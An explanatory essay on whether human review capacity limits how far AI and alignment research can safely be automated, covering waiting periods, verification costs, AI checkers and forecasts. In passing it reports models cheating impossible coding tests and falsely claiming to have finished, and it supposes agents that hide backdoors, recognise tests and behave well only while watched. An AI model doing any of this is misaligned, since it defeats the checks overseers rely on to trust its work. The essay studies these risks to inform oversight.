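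Mo proposes letting agents explore freely and having people check more thoroughly when someone is about to assert a claim. The final experiment could then pass a careful human check while an earlier one it depends on has had none. It would be sensible to also give each conclusion the lowest review status of any result it relies on. Mo also wants software to record which results depend on which, and to flag all the dependent results when an earlier one changes. This limits the damage but can send dozens of results back to the review queue at once. Mo acknowledges that such detailed records require storage and infrastructure and can raise privacy concerns.

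### Waiting periods as review time

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before AI companies may use a much stronger model to help improve later ones. A government agency could extend the period. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

Sixty calendar days contain about 43 working days, so a reviewer who takes three working days per check would finish 14 checks. In 90 days, the same reviewer would finish 21. Even if none of these checks found an error, the error rate could be as high as 19% after 14 checks, or 13% after 21. Reviewing the 53 items from Purdue would take four people in 60 days or three in 90, assuming each could review any item.

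Waiting before relying on a new model helps most with a fixed set of questions, such as whether the model is safe. It doesn't clear a general backlog, because the older models keep producing results. At 20 results per working day, they would add about 860 during a 60-day wait. But a laboratory could use the wait to measure the new model's error rate on trial results. At three checks a day, 60 spot checks and 30 planted errors would take 30 working days.

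Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment, long enough for about three of the three-day checks. The commitment, quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, covers only research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. As worded, it would let a new model start on alignment research immediately and add to the safety results that people have to check.

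Amodei's proposal is mainly meant to prevent AI models from building their own successors without human intervention or understanding, not to create time for review. An earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argues more broadly for slowing AI progress so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

Critics argue that the wait is too short to do this. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland calls this helpful but recommends a longer wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that superintelligence would be delayed by only about four months, because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Both estimates use a model from the AI Futures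 Project, so they aren't independent. Häggström considers the 14-day commitment wholly inadequate, since the waits would add up to only 12 weeks over six more generations of models, a number Häggström thinks is optimistic.

A delay that barely slows AI progress can still give people time to check things. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland's modelling suggests that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. But according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei credits the delay with helping the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix over 18,000 security issues. A company that waits without assigning more people to checking would gain much less.

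## Whether review capacity limits how far research can safely be automated

Waiting periods and queue limits slow research down so that people can keep up. Some researchers think the problem is a lasting one, and that the speed of human checking caps how fast agents can safely do research. Their argument has three premises:

1. People should base high-stakes decisions only on results that someone has adequately checked.
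2. Adequate checking takes the time of qualified people.
3. The supply of that time grows slowly.

If all three are true, agents can safely supply at most *C*/(*q·t*) results a day for such decisions, which is the reviewers' daily hours divided by the average hours of checking per result.

### Whom the cap holds back

The first premise is about what people should do, and a laboratory that ignores it can work as fast as its agents do. Suppose two laboratories have agents that each day produce 20 results per laboratory, one of them wrong. One laboratory uses only the three results its reviewer checks. The other uses all 20, 19 right and one wrong. On average, the second laboratory gains more unless a wrong result does more than about 16 times as much harm as a right one does good.

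An error in a decision about releasing a model could cost far more than that, but other people may bear much of the cost. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that it is rational for a firm to deploy work that nobody has verified, because the firm keeps the gains while society bears much of the risk. They want liability rules that make firms pay for such harm. Without such rules, or pacing rules that apply to every company, the cap slows only the careful laboratories, so it is a poor forecast of how fast research will go.

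Capping safety research alone at the pace of human review could also backfire. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) worries about a period when AI does most of the work of making AI more capable, while safety work still depends on slow, scarce humans. Carlsmith calls this "a recipe for disaster" unless developers hold capabilities back or little safety work turns out to be needed. A company that capped only its safety research might end up less safe than one that used some unchecked safety results. Limited review capacity is therefore a reason to slow both safety and capabilities research, or to find better ways to check results.

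### How slowly reviewers' time grows

Catalini and colleagues make the most general argument for a cap, which covers the whole economy. They argue that the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the outcome falls much less because it depends on human attention and on experience that takes years to build. They point out that the first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds. On longer tasks, agents can do a growing amount of work that people can't afford to verify.

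They also expect the supply of reviewers to shrink, because junior staff lose the routine work they used to learn from and senior experts turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them.

The current supply of reviewers is small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI development. If 10,000 of them gave up their own research and each checked three results a day, they could check 30,000 results daily. Just 1,500 researchers would use all of that capacity if each had agents that produced 20 reports overnight.

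The third premise looks right if it is about hours, but the cap also depends on how many hours each result needs. In the earlier example of an automated checker, people checked 200 results instead of 1,600, an eighth as many. In the FactReview test, a report of the evidence cut reviewing time by 74%. If both savings applied together, the same reviewers could handle about 30 times as many results. It's far from certain that they would, and the checker would still have passed 16 wrong results out of 1,600, most of them without human review. The gain would also happen only once, and if agents' output doubled every year, it would cancel the gain in about five years.

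Catalini and colleagues assume that verification will stay expensive, so their model isn't evidence that it will. They themselves recommend investing heavily in tools that help people verify more.

### Is checking easier than producing?

People who expect to automate alignment research often reply that checking a piece of work takes much less effort than producing it. Leike, then at OpenAI, gives this as one of five reasons for optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Some tasks clearly have this property. Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* adds the example of a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write, though a user can quickly tell whether it works.

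For research, Leike's main evidence comes from the NeurIPS conference. Writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours, and reviewing it takes about 12 (four reviewers at three hours each). Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions.

The 77% agreement is only 14.5 percentage points above the 62.5% expected if each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random. Agreement also doesn't show that the accepted results are right, because two committees can miss the same bug.

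Even if 12 hours of review per paper were enough, there would still be a limit, though a higher one, on how much research people could check. In a 2,000-hour working year, a person could write two papers or do all the reviewing for about 167, so if everyone switched from writing to reviewing, people could keep up with roughly 83 times as much research. But agents can write papers with hardly any human time, so checking can make up almost all of the work left for people even if it is far easier than writing.

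Leike names some exceptions to the rule that checking work is easier than doing it. For example, it is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a scribble is your signature. Research by a malicious AI system might also be harder to check than to produce. Such a system could hide a backdoor in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would approve the code. Leike also leaves open how much easier checking is when it isn't safe to run the code.

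In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a reply to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Wentworth (2024) thinks that alignment research delegated to AI would usually go wrong, with flaws that the people delegating it wouldn't notice, but doesn't rule out that it could work. Wentworth expects that if you researched a random object in your house in depth, you would usually find a flaw you hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't know to look for.

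Wentworth concedes that this claim about household goods would be very expensive to test. A commenter replies that a buyer doesn't need a perfect product, only a better one than they could make themselves. That is a good answer for refrigerators, since a slightly noisy one still keeps food cold, but it is much weaker for a safety assessment, which a single hidden flaw can make worthless.

The two are partly answering different questions. Leike compares the effort of checking work with the effort of producing it, while Wentworth asks whether the check finds everything that matters. A review that takes 1% of the effort of producing the work but misses its most important flaw would be consistent with both views.

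Checking research also takes less effort when people understand the field well. In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a 2022 online discussion of Leike's plan, one commenter guesses that designing AES, a standard encryption method, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning how to recognise a good encryption method. Once people knew which attacks to try, checking a new design was much easier. Alignment research is young, and *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* objects that it is currently difficult to evaluate.

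Another objection in the 2022 discussion is that training agents to write proposals that reviewers approve of rewards proposals that fool reviewers as well as good ones. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. One commenter supposes that 2<sup>200</sup> possible proposals look promising and only 2<sup>100</sup> of those are correct, in which case a promising proposal picked at random would almost certainly be wrong.

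But another commenter points out that the same counting argument would also discredit proposals written by people. People usually try to write correct proposals rather than picking them at random, which makes a promising one much more likely to be right. Whether agents do the same depends on how developers train them, and an agent that imitates careful researchers may be safer than one rewarded for approval.

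One argument for strict review is that rejecting good proposals matters much less than accepting bad ones, because agents can always write more. Strictness helps with safety but takes up more review capacity. If reviewers accept only one in ten good proposals, they have to check at least ten for each one they accept.

### When people aren't the best checkers

The second premise assumes that human checking is the kind that counts, but people miss many errors. In the medical journal trials, reviewers caught roughly a third of the planted errors. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), researchers re-examined 30 computer tasks that people had marked as successfully completed by an AI agent, and judged that eight had failed. The sample is small and the researchers used their own guidelines, but eight in 30 would be a high error rate for the people whose judgement is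 supposed to be the standard.

Nobody has a good measurement of how well safety researchers notice flawed work. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes testing this by giving them flawed work without warning, though its author now thinks most of the plan wouldn't work in its current form.

Machines may already be better than people at some checks. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks and reviewed each other's work. Maier concludes that the agents were reliable checkers when they ran the code, but had few new ideas. About a third of the agents in the first laboratory openly corrected one of their own claims before publishing it. At three working days per study, which is the review time Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate for their own agents' output, one human reviewer per laboratory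 would have needed 16 weeks.

Agents can also help build the checkers. In the project on computer tasks, an agent that started with no instructions from the human expert built a checker about 70% as good as the expert's in 5% of the time. When it started from the expert's best version, it found improvements that did not make the checker accept more failed tasks as successes.

Mo objects that using AI to verify AI leads to a regress. If people can't trust an agent's research without a check, they can't trust another agent's check without a further check, and only human judgement can end the regress. Catalini and colleagues similarly warn that AI systems with the same blind spots will give people false confidence.

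Despite the regress, people can test the checker instead of checking every result themselves. Comparing a reviewing model with people on 200 planted errors takes people about 400 hours, whether the model then reviews 1,600 results or 16,000. The second premise is therefore too strong for ordinary bugs and leaks. Mo is much harder to answer when people don't recognise the errors, because they can't plant them or tell whether the checker has found them.

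This suggests automating the tasks with objective scores first. Anthropic did so in April 2026, choosing an alignment problem with one clear measure of success. It notes that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat. Its agents could try so many ideas that quantity might make up for their weaker sense of which were promising. Anthropic concludes that evaluation, rather than coming up with ideas, could become the main bottleneck in alignment research. It also warns of an "alien science", in which models' ideas become too strange for people to verify.

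### Errors that reviewers can't recognise

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, make the strongest case for a limit on how far alignment research in particular can safely be automated. In the plan described earlier, each generation of agents helps people estimate how likely the next one is to be scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents aren't scheming, and argue that people could still become confident in a badly wrong estimate without any agent trying to deceive them.

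The argument starts from hard-to-supervise tasks, where human judgement errs systematically. Capabilities researchers can train a model, run a benchmark and see whether the score went up. Alignment researchers have no such score, and experts may disagree about what a test shows even with the same data.

Science has recovered from many bad judgements. Bowkis and colleagues mention the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. The belief did no great harm, so physicists had time to correct it through experiments and a better theory. A company that wrongly believes its next model is safe may discover the mistake only by deploying it.

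Agents' errors may also be unusually hard to spot, partly because of how developers train the agents. Suppose 100 results contain ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find ten errors and miss ten. The developer then trains the agents on the reviewers' verdicts, and each kind of error becomes rarer in proportion to how often reviewers catch it. The next 100 results contain one obvious error and nine subtle ones. The reviewers now find about two errors instead of ten, which looks like great progress, but they still miss about eight.

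Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that tests whether a model is scheming and names the file scheming_test.py. A model that sees the file name could realize it is being tested and behave well for that reason. A reviewer can easily fix this once they notice it, but may not think to look. If agents later also invent the measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect every experiment that tries to improve results on it.

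The most important problem for review capacity is how to combine a large body of evidence. Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and agents then produce ten papers that each reduce the odds by a factor of three. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and they show nothing if that theory is wrong. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, the probability of scheming is still about 1 in 20. Ten more papers based on the same theory would hardly change that.

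A reviewer could check each of these papers perfectly and find no error, because the mistake is in treating the papers as independent. Agents make such mistakes more likely because copies of one model share training and tend to reason in similar ways, and because they can produce far more papers than people can compare.

This argument is about what could happen, and it would be hard to measure how often it does. Bowkis and colleagues do cite some failures in models from early 2026. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The researchers acknowledge that many errors of this kind are still fairly easy to catch. Nobody has a good count of the errors that are harder to catch, which are the ones that worry them.

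### Why hiring more reviewers isn't enough

Adding reviewers raises *C*, which would clear a backlog of ordinary errors and let several reviewers check each result. If every reviewer independently catches a third of the errors, five reviewers together miss 13% and ten miss about 2%. But if a fifth of the errors are of a kind that no reviewer recognises, even a thousand reviewers will miss them.

Dividing the work between more people can also make shared assumptions harder to notice. If ten reviewers each read one of ten papers on scheming, they may all miss that the papers depend on the same theory. Somebody has to look at the evidence as a whole, and that job is hard to split between reviewers.

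Better reviewers would help somewhat. Bowkis and colleagues suggest selecting and training reviewers carefully, having them deliberate in a structured way, and making agents point out the most important decisions. They expect these measures to fall short because human judgement has limits. Their guess is plausible, and in the BMJ trial, training did little to help reviewers find more errors.

They see more promise in two other approaches, both unproven. One is to train agents on tasks that people can judge and test whether the good behaviour carries over to tasks people can't judge. The other is scalable oversight, such as breaking a hard question into easier ones or having two AI systems debate it. When the question is whether a model is safe, breaking it up still leaves people with some hard judgements to make and correlated answers to combine.

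Bowkis and colleagues also propose reducing the amount of research people have to check. Agents would periodically replace a large body of research with a few new experiments designed to capture its findings. If 20 experiments could replace 1,600, and each took two hours to check, review would take 40 hours instead of 3,200. A separate agent would test the replacement by trying to predict the original conclusions from the new experiments alone. This would show whether the new experiments captured those conclusions, but the conclusions could still be wrong.

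### Judging the process as well as the output

Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because people can evaluate how work was produced as well as the work itself. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can check the physics or find out who wrote it. Researchers can similarly study how an agent behaves on tasks they can check, examine its internal workings, and try to predict whether it will behave as well on tasks they can't.

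Evidence about an agent lets reviewers cover more work because it applies to everything the agent produces. They have to gather it again for each new model, but not for each result. Predictions based on this evidence may be wrong, however, and Carlsmith warns that a scheming agent could behave well while people are studying it.

Carlsmith divides research by how people judge it:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
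|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A score | Lowering the rate of reward hacking |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and interpretation | Testing whether a method of oversight works |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing about it | Deciding whether a plan for building safe AI makes sense |

Carlsmith argues that people have a good record of judging normal science but a weak one in fields like philosophy and futurism, where disagreements can last for centuries. Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental part of alignment research first, then use many automated researchers to test and improve ways of evaluating the conceptual part.

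Bowkis and colleagues think the line is less clear, because even an agent running a routine experiment decides which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to present the results. These choices affect the later safety assessment. Carlsmith accepts that the final case for a model's safety is partly conceptual, but hopes that the first good automated researchers won't need many new concepts that only argument can test, and much of the disagreement is about whether they will.

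Carlsmith also points out that human checking doesn't have to hold up research directly. Agents could continue while people evaluated the work, and people would step in only when they found a problem. Review capacity would then limit decisions based on the results rather than the number of experiments. A reviewer who checks three results a day can check 100 in about seven weeks. If a company releases a model every three months and each release depends on 100 results, one reviewer is enough, however many other experiments the agents have run. If each release depends on 10,000 results, the company would need about 50 reviewers.

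The number of results behind each decision matters more than the total output. Bowkis and colleagues expect that number to grow, and warn that if an agent picks the most important papers, people still have to trust its choice.

### Whether compute runs out first

If agents had to wait for compute, people might have time to check everything. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee, giving a company 900 times as much mental work. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be only 2 to 20 times faster, and most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute.

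The interviews are a useful record of what some insiders thought in 2024, but five people from the interviewers' own networks are a small and biased sample. More importantly, the scenario assumes a fully automated company in which the copies can do all the staff's work, including review, so it can't show whether human review would become a bottleneck first.

Evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the question either. Scher writes that the extent to which compute limits frontier research is "not publicly established". About half of the innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 processors provide. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers still need large experiments to find out which to keep. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which tests agents on research from idea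 to finished paper, concludes that compute is not the bottleneck for them.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that coding agents for a single top researcher at OpenAI cost up to $23,000 a day. That would keep about 240 agents running around the clock at the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, though OpenAI's agents may well cost more. OpenAI also says that agents working on their own complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and that humans are still central. In everyday use, a person or an automated system has to find out which attempts did not succeed.

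The size of the experiments largely determines whether computing power or review capacity limits the research first. Eight processors provide 192 processor-hours a day. A reviewer who checks three results a day can keep up if each result takes at least 64 processor-hours. If each takes half a processor-hour, the same processors can produce 384 results a day, and the reviewer can check less than 1% of them.

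Compute can also limit what agents produce while review capacity limits how much of that output people can safely use. At Purdue, usage limits restricted the agents' work, but buying more compute would have made the review backlog worse.

### The forecast of a 30,000-fold gap

Mo calculates that if human checking capacity stays constant, the gap between scientific output and people's ability to check it could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 in five years. The calculation extrapolates from METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every seven months, and more recently every four. Five years contain about eight doublings at the slower rate and 15 at the faster one, which gives a range of 2<sup>8</sup> to 2<sup>15</sup>.

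The calculation wrongly treats the length of a task as a measure of output. If agents go from one-hour tasks to 30,000-hour tasks, each task becomes as long as 15 years of a person's work, but the number of results to review doesn't necessarily grow 30,000-fold. An agent might spend those hours on one very large project, which could be harder to check than a one-hour task without being 30,000 times harder. The number of results depends more on how many agents people can afford to run and how much compute each experiment takes.

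The table gives a different estimate, based on costs. It assumes that the price of a given level of AI capability keeps falling fivefold a year, the slower of the rates Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, and that a team's budget and the price of processor time stay the same for five years.

| What the forecast measures | Growth in five years |
|---|---|
| Task length, doubling every seven months | About 250 times, as Mo rounds it |
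| Task length, doubling every four months | About 30,000 times |
| Results per dollar, if the AI model is the only cost | About 3,000 times |
| Results per dollar, if processor time is 78% of the cost at the start | Less than 1.3 times |

Processor time accounted for 78% of the costs in Salunkhe and colleagues' attempts to reproduce machine learning papers. Even if the AI model became free, a team doing that kind of work would save only 22%. Depending on the experiment, the same fall in model prices could lead to thousands of times as many results or hardly any more. In practice, processor time would probably get cheaper too, and teams might spend their savings on better models or their budgets might grow.

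Mo's other assumption, that human capacity stays constant, is too pessimistic. If the number of reviewers grew by 10% a year, there would be 1.6 times as many after five years. If better tools also let each of them handle 30 times as many results, review capacity would grow about 48-fold. The work would then grow about 5 times as much as capacity if it increased 250-fold, and about 600 times as much if it increased 30,000-fold. The forecast also leaves out the agents' own checking, which should improve as they become able to do longer tasks.

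The gap between what agents produce and what people check could still be large. The researcher who gets 20 reports a day and checks three is already far behind, and with ten times as many reports, checking three would leave more than 98% unchecked. Predicting how fast the gap will grow requires counting the results agents produce and measuring how long adequate checks take. The length of the tasks agents can complete is a poor substitute for either measurement.
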